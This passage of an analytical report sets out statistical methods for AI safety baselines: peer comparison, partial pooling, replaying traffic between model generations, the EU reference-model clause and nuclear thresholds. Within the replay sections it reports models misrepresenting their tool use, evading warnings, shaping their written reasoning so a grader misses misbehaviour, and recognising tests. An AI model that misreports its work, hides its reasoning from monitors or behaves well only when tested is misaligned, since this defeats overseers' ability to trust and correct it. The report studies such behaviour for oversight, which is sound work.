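Millions of sessions make each firm's own rate precise, but they don't make up for the small number of firms. Chance moves a count of independent incidents by about its square root, so if each developer had one million sessions, A's 12 incidents could easily have been 9 or 15, and the differences among the five lower firms would be no bigger than chance would produce. With 100 million sessions each, A would have 1,200 incidents and E 1,100. Chance would typically move the gap between them by about 48, so A's rate is probably higher than E's, but the regulator still wouldn't know whether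 acceptable firms usually differ by that much. With enough sessions, even trivial differences between firms become statistically significant, so significance stops being a useful test.

(Incidents may also come in bursts. If one bad release caused 300 of A's 1,200, the true uncertainty would be larger than the square root suggests.)

In simulations for *Intuitive joint priors for variance parameters* (2019), adding more groups improved estimates more than making each group larger. With only five groups, the variance between groups was hard to estimate, whether each group had 10 people or 50.

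Collecting more quarters doesn't solve the problem either. Ten quarters of reports from six firms give 60 results, which would be just enough for Wilks's rule if they were independent, but they are repeated measurements of the same six firms. If half of the variation comes from lasting differences between firms, the 60 results are equivalent to about 11 independent ones for estimating the industry average, and adding more quarters could never raise that above 12.

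### Partial pooling

Rather than draw a line, a regulator could ask what F's underlying rate probably is. Partial pooling answers this by combining a firm's own data with the group's, weighted by how informative each is:

estimate = w × the firm's own rate + (1 − w) × the group average

w = spread² ÷ (spread² + noise²)

Here "spread" is the standard deviation of the firms' true rates, and "noise" is how far chance typically moves a firm's reported rate. A noisy figure gets a small weight, so the estimate moves, or shrinks, towards the firms' average. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) explains that noisy groups, here firms, also count for less in that average. The method is most likely to improve on the raw figure when that figure is noisy and the average is a good guide to the firm.

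Suppose the five other developers have had about 100 million sessions each, so that chance hardly affects their rates, and F is a newcomer with one million sessions and 35 incidents. The noise in F's rate is about 5.9, the square root of 35. If the spread is 2.39, w is 5.7 ÷ (5.7 + 35), or 0.14, and F's estimated rate is 0.14 × 35 + 0.86 × 12.2, or 15.4. Pooling lowers F's rate from almost three times the average to slightly above the rates of the five others.

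That result depends on the spread, which we can estimate only as between 1.4 and 6.9 from five firms. The next table gives F's estimated rate for three values of the spread and three levels of exposure.

| F's sessions (reported rate 35 in each case) | Spread 1.4 | Spread 2.4 | Spread 6.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 13.5 | 15.4 | 25.3 |
| 10 million | 20.6 | 26.3 | 33.4 |
| 100 million | 31.7 | 33.7 | 34.8 |

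With 100 million sessions the estimates nearly agree, so the method matters little for the largest firms. With one million, F looks like either an ordinary developer that had a bad quarter or one with twice the normal rate, depending on a number the regulator doesn't know.

Bayesian statisticians deal with this by adding a prior, a statement of which values of the spread are plausible, made before seeing the data. When there are few groups, the choice of prior strongly affects the estimate. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) illustrates this with eight schools that had each run a coaching programme for the SAT, the American college entrance test. Under a flat prior, which treats all values of the spread as equally likely, most values below 20 points remained plausible, along with some higher ones. Another prior, of a kind often presented as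 neutral, gave a clearly lower spread and pooled the schools' results more, pulling them closer together. With one or two groups, Gelman's preferred flat prior implies an infinite spread and no pooling. With four or five, he worried that it would overestimate the spread and pool too little.

For small numbers of groups, he recommended a family of priors that gently discourages very large values, including the half-Cauchy. But in the five-group simulations of *Intuitive joint priors for variance parameters*, the half-Cauchy gave the least stable results of the priors tested. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* counts the influence of the prior as a strength because it lets analysts bring in outside information, which is reasonable if they have some. A regulator of frontier AI would have little evidence of how much safe developers differ, and a firm it criticised could point to another defensible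 prior under which the firm looked normal.

Partial pooling also makes outliers harder to detect. It assumes that F belongs to the same family as the other firms, which is the point in question, and then pulls F's estimate towards theirs. Marshall and Spiegelhalter (2007), in *Identifying outliers in Bayesian hierarchical models*, warn that this shrinkage tends to mask divergent units. A regulator can sensibly use partial pooling to avoid overreacting to a small firm's bad quarter, but should look for outliers by leaving each firm out in turn and comparing it with the rest.

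### The Bristol heart surgery inquiry

One well-documented case shows that a bad performer can be found even in a small group. In the late 1990s a British public inquiry examined heart surgery on children at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, after suggestions that too many had died there between 1984 and 1995. Only twelve English centres did enough of this surgery to compare. The figures below, from Marshall and Spiegelhalter, cover open-heart operations on children under one year old from 1991 to 1995. The last column is calculated from the other two.

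| Centre | Operations | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol | 143 | 41 | 28.7% |
| Leicester | 187 | 25 | 13.4% |
| Leeds | 323 | 24 | 7.4% |
| Oxford | 122 | 23 | 18.9% |
| Guy's | 164 | 25 | 15.2% |
| Liverpool | 405 | 42 | 10.4% |
| Southampton | 239 | 24 | 10.0% |
| Great Ormond Street | 482 | 53 | 11.0% |
| Newcastle | 195 | 26 | 13.3% |
| Harefield | 177 | 25 | 14.1% |
| Birmingham | 581 | 58 | 10.0% |
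| Brompton | 301 | 31 | 10.3% |

Twelve centres are just enough for the crude rule to flag Bristol. The mean plus two standard deviations of the twelve percentages is 24.8%, and Bristol is above it. With six centres, the rule fails to flag Bristol. If Bristol is grouped with the next five centres in the table, the threshold is 30.6%. If it is grouped with the last five, the threshold is 28.8%, a tenth of a percentage point above Bristol's figure.

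Bristol stands out from both groups when it is left out of the calculation, but less clearly from the first five centres. The last five had such similar results that Bristol is an extreme outlier beside them. The first five ranged from 7% to 19%, and a gap as large as Bristol's would arise by chance about once in 63 tries, or about once in ten for the worst of six centres. Leaving a centre out can also make another look divergent. Without Bristol, the line for the remaining eleven falls to 18.5%, just below Oxford's 18.9%, although the inquiry's experts did not identify Oxford as divergent.

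Those experts used a more careful version of the same idea. In *An initial synthesis of statistical sources*, Spiegelhalter (1999) removed Bristol, estimated how much the other eleven centres varied beyond chance, and predicted how many deaths a typical centre would have had with Bristol's number of cases. The excess was Bristol's actual deaths minus that prediction. He then did the same for every other centre.

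He used "typical" to mean the average centre, not the average patient. His example was three clinics with 110 deaths among 1,000 patients, 5 among 100 and 1 among 100. The overall death rate is 9.6%, which mostly reflects the big clinic, while he put the average clinic's rate nearer 5%. A rate pooled over all AI sessions would likewise be dominated by the developer with the most users.

He called separate estimates of the spread from eleven centres "very unreliable", so he assumed that the spreads for different operations and age groups were related and used each to help estimate the others. An AI regulator with several indicators could try the same thing if it had reason to think that developers differ by similar proportions on each.

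Marshall and Spiegelhalter later tested the under-ones figures in several ways. The chance of a typical centre having as many deaths as Bristol was 0.002 with Bristol left out of the norm and 0.024 with it included. They suggest multiplying small probabilities by the number of centres tested, which raises these figures to 0.024 and 0.29, so only the result with Bristol left out still gives cause for alarm. When they predicted Bristol's deaths from its own partially pooled rate, the probability was 0.23 even before that correction, and Bristol hardly looked unusual.

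They also divided all the numbers by ten, which gave Bristol 4 deaths in 14 operations. The mortality rate was about the same, but the probability rose to 0.056 because there were fewer events. AI developers are better placed than hospitals here, since a widely used agent can produce plenty of events. Finally, they returned to the original numbers and added a prior that assumed the centres were fairly alike. This lowered the probability 200-fold, to 0.00001, but Bristol was an outlier with or without the prior.

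The spread between centres remained almost unknown. Marshall and Spiegelhalter's estimate from the eleven other centres is consistent with the odds of death at a high-mortality centre being anywhere from 4% higher than at a low-mortality one to six times as high. Bristol stood out because its gap from the others was too large for that uncertainty to explain.

The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Statistics Relating to the Clinical Performance of Paediatric Cardiac Surgical Services* gives the experts' final estimate that the 41 deaths among children under one were 24.1 more than a typical centre would have had, with a 95% range of 12 to 34. The estimate for all ages is about 30 to 35 excess deaths after open-heart surgery between 1991 and 1995. Mortality among children under one had fallen elsewhere from 21% in the mid-1980s to 12%, but not at Bristol.

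The experts acknowledged that all their data sources were flawed. They trusted the result because two national sources, one administrative and one compiled by surgeons, broadly agreed, and because Bristol's mortality was about double that elsewhere in five years out of seven. They judged that they could have identified only "gross divergence" with confidence. If Bristol's mortality had been 50% higher than elsewhere instead of 100%, they could hardly have ruled out that the gap came from differences in patients, in the coding of operations or in the follow-up of children after surgery. In the six-developer example, a firm 50% above the others' average would have a rate of about 18.

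Harefield was a second outlier, with a consistent excess of deaths among children over one. The experts treated this excess with caution because the hospital did pioneering transplant work and had a reputation for taking difficult cases from abroad. AI developers also differ in their users and products, so a firm can stand out for reasons other than carelessness.

The finding was also slow to emerge. The experts thought a simple analysis might have revealed the pattern by around 1990, but Bristol's result for that year matched the national average and could have reassured anyone who looked at it alone. The evidence that settled the matter covered four years of operations. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI would release more than twenty successive top models in four years.

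## Can a baseline survive the replacement of the model it was measured on?

When models are replaced every few months, a regulator can compare each new model with its predecessor by running both on the same tasks. This predecessor comparison doesn't require data from other firms or a long record. It works fairly well across one replacement, but small deteriorations can add up unnoticed over many replacements unless someone also keeps an older model, or its results, as a fixed reference.

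### The same conversations, two models

In a hypothetical example, a developer takes 10,000 conversations that users had with the old model and removes the last reply from each. The old and new models then each write that reply again under the same conditions. A grader, usually another AI model, flags replies that break a rule.

| | New model flagged | New model not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Old model flagged | 100 | 30 |
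| Old model not flagged | 55 | 9,815 |

The old model has 130 flags and the new one 155, a rise of 19%. To find out whether chance could explain it, a statistician ignores the 100 conversations where both models failed and the 9,815 where neither did, because they show no difference between the models. In the other 85, if the models were equally safe, either one would be equally likely to be the one that failed. The new model failed in 55 of them and the old one in 30:

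z = (55 − 30) ÷ √(55 + 30) = 2.7

By McNemar's test, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 150 comparisons. An analyst who treated the two sets of replies as independent samples would get a z of only 1.5, which would arise by chance about once in seven comparisons. With the same rates, that analyst would need about 33,000 conversations per model, instead of 10,000, to match the z from McNemar's test.

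Pairing helps because some conversations are hard for any model, and those cancel out. If failures depend mostly on chance in the individual reply, both models will fail on few of the same conversations, and pairing will help little. With only 10 shared failures instead of 100, the same totals would give a paired z of 1.5 too.

Even the paired result shows only that the new model is probably between 5% and 33% worse, so a regulator who tolerated a 10% deterioration couldn't tell whether the new model was within the limit.

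### Replaying real traffic

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested traffic replay across four successive models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, covering three replacements. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. For each replacement, the new model wrote the next reply in conversations that users had had with its predecessor. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the results of a tool. After release, the team measured how often each kind occurred in the new model's real traffic.

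OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least that factor, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

Replay did less well against the much simpler forecast that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one did. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in only 3 of the other 9. The old model's live rate is therefore a decent baseline for about half the categories, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

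The baseline also changes while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, the rate varied more during a single model's time in service than it did from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 and compared the result with its live traffic. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the live system. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in what users asked, which a developer cannot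 control, mattered less. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its replay software.

OpenAI has since begun to compare one replay with another, so that faults in the software affect both models alike. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 on the same GPT-5.5 conversations. Disallowed sexual content rose from about 0.05% of replies with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with Sol, and disallowed mental health responses fell from about 0.03% to 0.02%. Sol also misrepresented its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI used a test that treats the samples as independent, and counted a change as significant if chance would produce it less than one time in ten. It did not correct for testing many categories, so a developer that tracked 20 categories this way could expect up to two false signals per release on average.

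Pairing may help less in practice than in the invented example. According to the system card, pairing the samples made little difference to the margins of error when OpenAI checked its replay of GPT-5.5 against GPT-5.5's live traffic. At such low rates, whether a reply is flagged probably depends more on random variation between replies than on the conversation.

Low rates also limit what replay can measure. OpenAI doesn't expect it to detect behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Even for behaviour 20 times as common, at 10 cases per 100,000 replies, precise comparisons between models are impractical. A developer would need about 12 million conversations to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 95% confidence level, that its new model was no more than 10% worse. This assumes that the models are in fact equal and that their flags rarely coincide.

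### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor

Replay is harder for agents, because their next step depends on files and services that may have changed since the original session. OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses. In September 2026, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. Serious misbehaviour means an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

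How much better Astra looks depends on the test.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a decoy target during very hard hacking problems | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning in a workplace task | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in a realistic workplace, with the default confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
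| Serious flags in replayed coding tasks | Baseline | About 53% fewer |

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts the large gaps on purpose-built tests with the small ones in realistic settings, and adds that less serious flags in the replay were almost as common for Astra as for Sol. The post attributes this to OpenAI's training, which it says removes particular faults without fixing their causes. That can't fully explain the results, because OpenAI wrote the warning test after Astra had finished training, and the failure rate still fell by more than two-thirds. But a regulator who wants to know how much safer daily use has become should give more weight to the last two rows.

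Some tests also favour the newer model because of how they were built. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful help) came from attackers told to defeat GPT models, and the company acknowledges that the prompts were designed to break earlier models. A test assembled from the old model's failures contains few prompts that only the new model would fail. Randomly sampled traffic avoids this bias.

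Part of the 53% drop could be an artefact, because the grader looks for misbehaviour in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. If the grader catches a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour, the paired comparison is biased, and replaying more tasks would not remove the bias. The grader's catch rate for Astra would have to be less than half its rate for Sol to explain the whole drop. That seems unlikely, since OpenAI saw the evasion mainly when it told the model to evade.

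Finally, Sol was a poor baseline. Two months earlier, OpenAI had found that it committed serious misbehaviour in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5. If Sol's rate was double GPT-5.5's, Astra's improvement only brought the rate back to about GPT-5.5's level.

### Shared questions

Exam boards have a way to compare candidates who sat different papers. They put some of the same questions in both and use item response theory, a model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the candidate's ability and the question's difficulty:

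chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is ability, b is difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. Suppose that a is 1 and that an old model scored 50% on an old test whose questions all have difficulty 0, so its ability is 0. A new model scores 50% on the new questions in a newer test and 88% on 20 old questions included in it. The new model's ability must therefore be about 2, and so must the difficulty of the new questions, which means the matching 50% scores do not show that the two models are equally able.

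AI researchers already use this method to track capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, treats each benchmark roughly as one exam question and estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. Two models can share a scale without having taken the same tests, as long as results from other models link them. METR fits a similar curve to measure how long a task AI can complete, using the time a skilled person needs in place of an estimated difficulty.

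The method assumes that a shared question is equally hard for every model generation. If the answers to 4 of the 20 shared questions had leaked into the new model's training data, a new model no more able than the old one would score about 60% on the 20 questions instead of 50%, and its estimated ability would be 0.4 instead of 0.

It also assumes that one number describes what the test measures, which is doubtful for safety. In OpenAI's tests, Sol gave acceptable replies in simulated mental health conversations 99.1% of the time, compared with 82.0% for GPT-5.5, but it scored lower than GPT-5.5 on avoiding gore (70.8% against 80.0%). A regulator would need a separate scale, with its own shared questions, for each kind of misbehaviour.

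### Short production runs

Factories faced a version of the turnover problem long before AI developers did. A control chart plots measurements from a production process over time, between limits that show how far chance normally moves them. Engineers usually want at least 20 samples of a product, each containing several parts, before they set the limits. A workshop that makes thirty of one part and fifty of the next never gets that many, so its engineers plot each part's deviation from its own target. A 10 mm shaft and a 40 mm shaft that are both 0.02 mm too thick produce the same point, so one chart can track the machine through every change of part.

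In AI, the developer's process for building and testing models would be the machine, and each model would be a short run. The target could be the rate the developer forecast before release. The figures Williams and colleagues published are enough to start such a chart. The table divides each model's real rate by its forecast rate, so 1.0 means the forecast was exactly right.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
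|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Hate | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Sexual content | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 1.4 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The forecasts for harassment were wrong by nearly the same factor each time, so OpenAI could multiply the next one by 1.8 and probably come close. The factor varies more in the other categories, and three data points aren't enough to tell a real change from ordinary variation.

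The method assumes that deviations vary by the same amount for every product. Where they don't, engineers divide each deviation by that product's usual spread, but a model that lasts two months is hardly around long enough to establish one. The measurement tools must also stay the same. OpenAI changed its replay software so much between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 that it could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts, so the series had to start again.

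### Borrowing from earlier patients

Medical researchers sometimes have too few patients to fill a comparison group, so they add patients who received the same placebo or standard treatment in earlier trials. Earlier patients may differ from current ones, so each counts for less than a full patient. In the simplest scheme, the statistician picks a weight between 0 and 1 for the earlier patients.

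Suppose the old AI model had 130 flags in 10,000 sessions and the new one has 25 in its first 1,000. Without borrowing from the old record, the new model's estimated rate is 2.5%. With full borrowing, it is 155 ÷ 11,000, or 1.4%. With a discount of 0.1, the old record counts as 13 flags in 1,000 sessions, and the estimate is 38 ÷ 2,000, or 1.9%. The estimate depends largely on the discount, so the choice of discount needs a justification.

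The best justification for discounting old data by a given amount is how much results have varied between past trials. For a 2013 trial of secukinumab, a drug for a form of spinal arthritis, researchers borrowed data from more than 500 placebo patients in eight earlier trials. Because those trials had produced different results, the researchers counted the 500 patients as 43, which still let them give the placebo to only 6 of their 30 new patients.

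The same calculation for AI shows that the old model's data are of very little use in estimating the new model's rates. Across nine kinds of disallowed content and the three replacements that Williams and colleagues studied, the median change in a rate was about 1.5-fold. If that is typical, the old model's rate predicts the new one's about as well as a count of three flagged events would, whether the old model ran a thousand sessions or a billion. At a rate of 1.3%, three events correspond to about 230 sessions, and a widely used agent would run that many within minutes of release. The old model's rate is useful mainly for very rare events, for which even three cases are a lot of information.

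The main assumption is that the next replacement will resemble past ones. A release that adds a new kind of tool may violate that assumption, and the regulator would find out only after data from the new model came in.

### The EU's safe reference model

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lets a provider avoid some duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The provider makes the comparison separately for each serious risk, such as help with biological weapons.

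To serve as a reference, a model must meet three conditions:

- It reached the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has its report.
- The provider knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The code presumes this for a provider's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

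The new model must also meet three conditions. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, although the provider may disregard small gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk. And there must be no known difference in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that could materially raise the risk. The provider must add a safety margin for uncertainty. It must also justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office, as shown in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text.

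In return, the provider doesn't have to commission outside evaluations of the model for that risk or give independent researchers free access to study it. If the comparison holds for every risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly update of its report.

Here a lower benchmark score counts as safer, because the benchmarks measure what a model could help someone do. A new flagship normally scores higher than the old one, so it will rarely qualify. The clause suits the smaller models that developers release alongside a flagship. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses Anthropic's three sizes of Claude as an example. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it has little left to do for the two smaller models.

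The code gives no figure for a negligible margin of error, though the size of the margin strongly affects which models pass. With no margin, a new model exactly as capable as the old one would have only about a one in a thousand chance of scoring no higher on all ten of a set of independent benchmarks. If the margin is generous, a model that is slightly more dangerous on every benchmark would pass.

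The code guards against long chains of comparisons. A model released since July 2025 can become a reference only after the full assessment, which a model that relied on the exemptions has not completed. So a provider apparently can't use model A to clear model B and then B to clear C. The code leaves a gap for models released before July 2025, which can serve as references without any assessment under it. If a reference loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the assessment work it skipped, and OpenAI would replace its top model two or three times in that period.

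### Ten releases, each 10% worse

A regulator that compared each model only with its predecessor would have no such guard. If the rule allowed each new model to be up to 10% worse than the last, then after ten releases the rate could be 1.1^10, or 2.6, times its starting value without any developer breaking the rule. At the pace of OpenAI's top models in 2026, ten releases would take less than two years. Statisticians who design drug trials call the same problem biocreep, in which each new drug is shown to be not much worse than the last, until the newest may be no better than a placebo.

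The factor of 2.6 is the worst case. If each release were equally likely to be about 10% better or worse, the rate after ten releases would typically be within about a third of the starting point. Sustained drift requires consistent pressure in one direction, such as customer demand for agents that give up less easily. OpenAI attributed part of Sol's worse behaviour to its greater persistence.

OpenAI's scores for avoiding gore worsened in small steps across four successive models, which failed on 12.3%, 16.9%, 20.0% and 29.2% of a set of difficult prompts, according to the system card. The percentages fit a set of 65 prompts, which would make the failures 8, 11, 13 and 19.

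| Comparison | Failures | z, treating the samples as independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 8 to 11 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 11 to 13 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 to 19 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 to 19 | 2.4 |

Chance would often produce a step as large as any one of these, but not the whole rise, which more than doubled the failure rate. The evidence is weaker than a z of 2.4 suggests, because gore was the worst of eight categories and starting from GPT-5.2 makes the rise look largest (GPT-5.1 had also failed 13). OpenAI noticed the final score and described performance as similar except on gore.

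A single bad release can also reset the baseline. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 2.3% of GPT-5.4's replies broke OpenAI's policy, compared with 13.2% of GPT-5.5's and 14.4% of Sol's. Sol's rate is close to its predecessor's but about six times GPT-5.4's.

### Keeping an older reference

Comparing every release with a fixed older model, as well as with its predecessor, can reveal gradual worsening. A rule could allow each model to be 10% worse than the last but never more than 20% worse than the fixed reference. Two consecutive 10% steps from the reference would break this rule because they compound to 21%. The drawback is that the reference becomes outdated as new models are released.

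The first difficulty is access to the old model, since developers retire their models. A developer can keep a private copy, and it can also store the old model's replies to a fixed set of conversations. If the grader changes, which is a common cause of breaks in the record, the developer can apply the new grader to both the stored replies and the new model's replies. Stored replies don't show how the old model would have answered prompts it never saw.

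Tests also become too easy as models improve. On one of OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, successive models resisted 64.9%, 97.1%, 99.8% and 100% of attacks. Sol also scored 100%, and OpenAI dropped the test with Astra because recent models had saturated it. A saturated test can't show which of two good models is better, but it can still show that a new model has got worse. Detecting that decline matters more for a safety baseline, so a regulator would have reason to keep running such tests after developers stop using them.

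New kinds of use are harder to handle. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card on always-on agents called "dots". No stored GPT-5 conversation resembles a week of such an agent's work. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that replay is robust when models gain substantially new abilities to act. A new kind of use has no old rate to compare with, so its baseline has to start from the first model that offers it.

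Models that recognise tests pose a different threat, because a newer model may behave better only when it detects a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether its sessions were tests or real use, it labelled 99% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. This favours replaying real conversations over using any fixed set of written test questions. As the events and products they mention become dated, old conversations may become easier to recognise as tests, so a fixed set of them could lose some of this advantage.

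Outsiders also generally can't see users' private conversations, as OpenAI points out. The company tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, and ran 100,000 of them through several of its models. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts picked the better of two models 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A regulator could use such a set to notice a large deterioration at any developer, including one that shares nothing, but not to enforce a 10% limit.

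Recent conversations reflect current use but don't reveal slow drift. A fixed set of older conversations preserves the starting point needed to detect that drift, but it becomes less like real use every month. If a model does well against its predecessor but poorly against the reference, either safety has drifted or the reference is out of date, and an investigator can read a sample of the flagged replies to find out which. Neither comparison shows whether the reference model was safe enough to begin with.

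## How can a threshold be set without a peer norm?

A regulator that can't calculate a peer norm can ask experts for a threshold, borrow one from another country, or derive one from the amount of risk it will tolerate. Regulators of reactors, aircraft and rockets have done all of these with little or no data. Many of their thresholds were rough, but that matters less if a firm that crosses one faces an investigation rather than a shutdown.

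### Two thresholds for emergency drills

In an emergency drill, a nuclear plant's staff must classify the emergency correctly, notify the authorities in time and recommend measures to protect the public. One of the NRC's indicators is the percentage of these tasks that they complete accurately and on time over eight quarters. NRC staff first planned a separate indicator for each kind of task, but dropped the idea after working out that a typical plant would perform only about 60 of these tasks a year, ten of them recommendations. With 20 recommendations in eight quarters, a single failure would have lowered a plant's score on that indicator by five percentage points.

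The NRC had no success rates for drills, so its staff inferred them from inspection reports on formal exercises held from 1994 through 1997. They assumed each exercise offered ten opportunities and counted a success wherever inspectors had recorded no problem. That gave 1,410 opportunities with 51 failures, a success rate of 96%.

To allow for ordinary variation, the staff took the square root of the average success rate and called the result, 9.7 percentage points, a "standard deviation". The NRC concedes that this may not be mathematically rigorous. It has no statistical meaning, because the result depends on whether the rate is written as a percentage or a fraction. The square root of 96 is about 9.8, but the square root of 0.96 is about 0.98, or 98 percentage points. The staff subtracted 9.7 from 96, got about 87, and rounded up to 90% because they didn't trust the analysis. For the Yellow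 threshold they subtracted three times as much, got 67%, and rounded up to 70%.

The usual formula for the standard deviation of a success rate, applied to the 120 opportunities a typical plant has in two years, gives a much smaller figure:

√(0.036 × 0.964 ÷ 120) = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points

Setting the line two of these below the average would put it at about 93%. If failures are independent, a plant that fails twice as often as the average has about a one in eleven chance of falling below 90% in any two-year period, and about an even chance of falling below 93%. The 93% line would also flag an average plant about 3% of the time, while the 90% line would almost never flag one.

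Failures in a drill are probably not independent, because one confused team can get several tasks wrong. Even if all ten tasks in a drill succeeded or failed together, the standard deviation would be only 5.4 points. The NRC's experts, who included state and industry staff, accepted 90% as a high standard that still left operators room to fix their own problems.

A small, well-rehearsed team could score well on this indicator every year while most of the emergency staff never took part. The NRC therefore added a second indicator, the share of key emergency staff who have taken part in a drill, an exercise or a real event in the past eight quarters. It had no data for this indicator. Some plants kept records, but to different standards. NRC staff proposed a threshold of 80%, and the industry accepted it. Some inspectors thought it too lenient to be useful, so the agency agreed to try it in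 the pilot programme and adjust it if necessary. The agency set the Yellow threshold at 60%, to match the spacing of the thresholds for drill performance. Both thresholds are still in force.

The NRC did revise its experts' first threshold for another indicator, lapses in protecting workers from radiation. A panel had used records from 28 sites to set the White line at more than five lapses in three years. In March 2000, after operators had submitted more data, the agency changed it to more than two in one year.

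The newest emergency indicator, introduced in January 2025, is based on expert judgement alone. It counts how often an emergency facility or essential equipment is out of action for more than 168 hours without a replacement. One such event in a quarter turns the indicator White, and three turn it Yellow. The experts used most of their judgement to define an event serious enough that a well-run plant should have none. A regulator can do the same for AI without knowing any normal rate, for example by counting each time an agent stays outside its developer's control for more than a day.

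### Spain borrows the American numbers

Spain has seven operating reactors, so it could not have repeated the NRC's calculation with its own fleet. The highest of seven results has only a 30% chance of exceeding the true 95th percentile. In 2004 Spain's regulator, the Consejo de Seguridad Nuclear (CSN), decided to adapt the American scheme instead. According to CSN's *Sistema Integrado de Supervisión de Centrales (SISC)* (2016), Spain uses the NRC's value wherever the two countries define an indicator identically, and sets its own where their rules differ.

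| Indicator | US thresholds (White, Yellow) | Spanish thresholds (White, Yellow) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours | Above 3, above 6 | Same |
| Success in drills | Below 90%, below 70% | Same |
| Participation in drills | Below 80%, below 60% | Same |
| Lapses in protecting workers from radiation, per year | Above 2, above 5 | Above 3, above 6 |
| Excessive radioactive releases, per year | Above 1, above 3 | Above 4, above 10 (or above a set dose) |

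Spain thus also took over the drill thresholds that the NRC had derived from its faulty standard deviation.

The American indicator for worker protection would not work in Spain because the two countries classify radiation zones differently. The manual reproduced in CSN's *Notificación de cambio en documentos del sistema de gestión* (2018) explains that the NRC counts lapses in zones above 10 millisieverts an hour, while the nearest Spanish category starts at 1 millisievert an hour. The Spanish indicator therefore covers more places where lapses can occur, which probably explains its higher thresholds. CSN says it tried to preserve the relative weight of the different safety areas.

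The manual also has a rule that would suit small AI developers. If a reactor has been critical for fewer than 2,400 hours in four quarters, CSN records its scram indicator as "not available", because a small denominator can produce misleadingly high values. At 2,400 hours, one scram gives a value of 2.9, just inside the Green band, so the cut-off also prevents a single scram from turning a reactor White.

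It was reasonable for Spain to borrow thresholds from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission because six of Spain's seven reactors are American designs and the commission had already done the risk modelling. No country has enough frontier AI developers for a regulator elsewhere to base thresholds on their record.

### Working back from a tolerable risk

The NRC set its upper scram thresholds by deciding how much extra risk of core damage was too much. Other regulators also start from a limit on acceptable risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that US aviation rules allow no more than one failure that would prevent safe flight and landing per billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator regards a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

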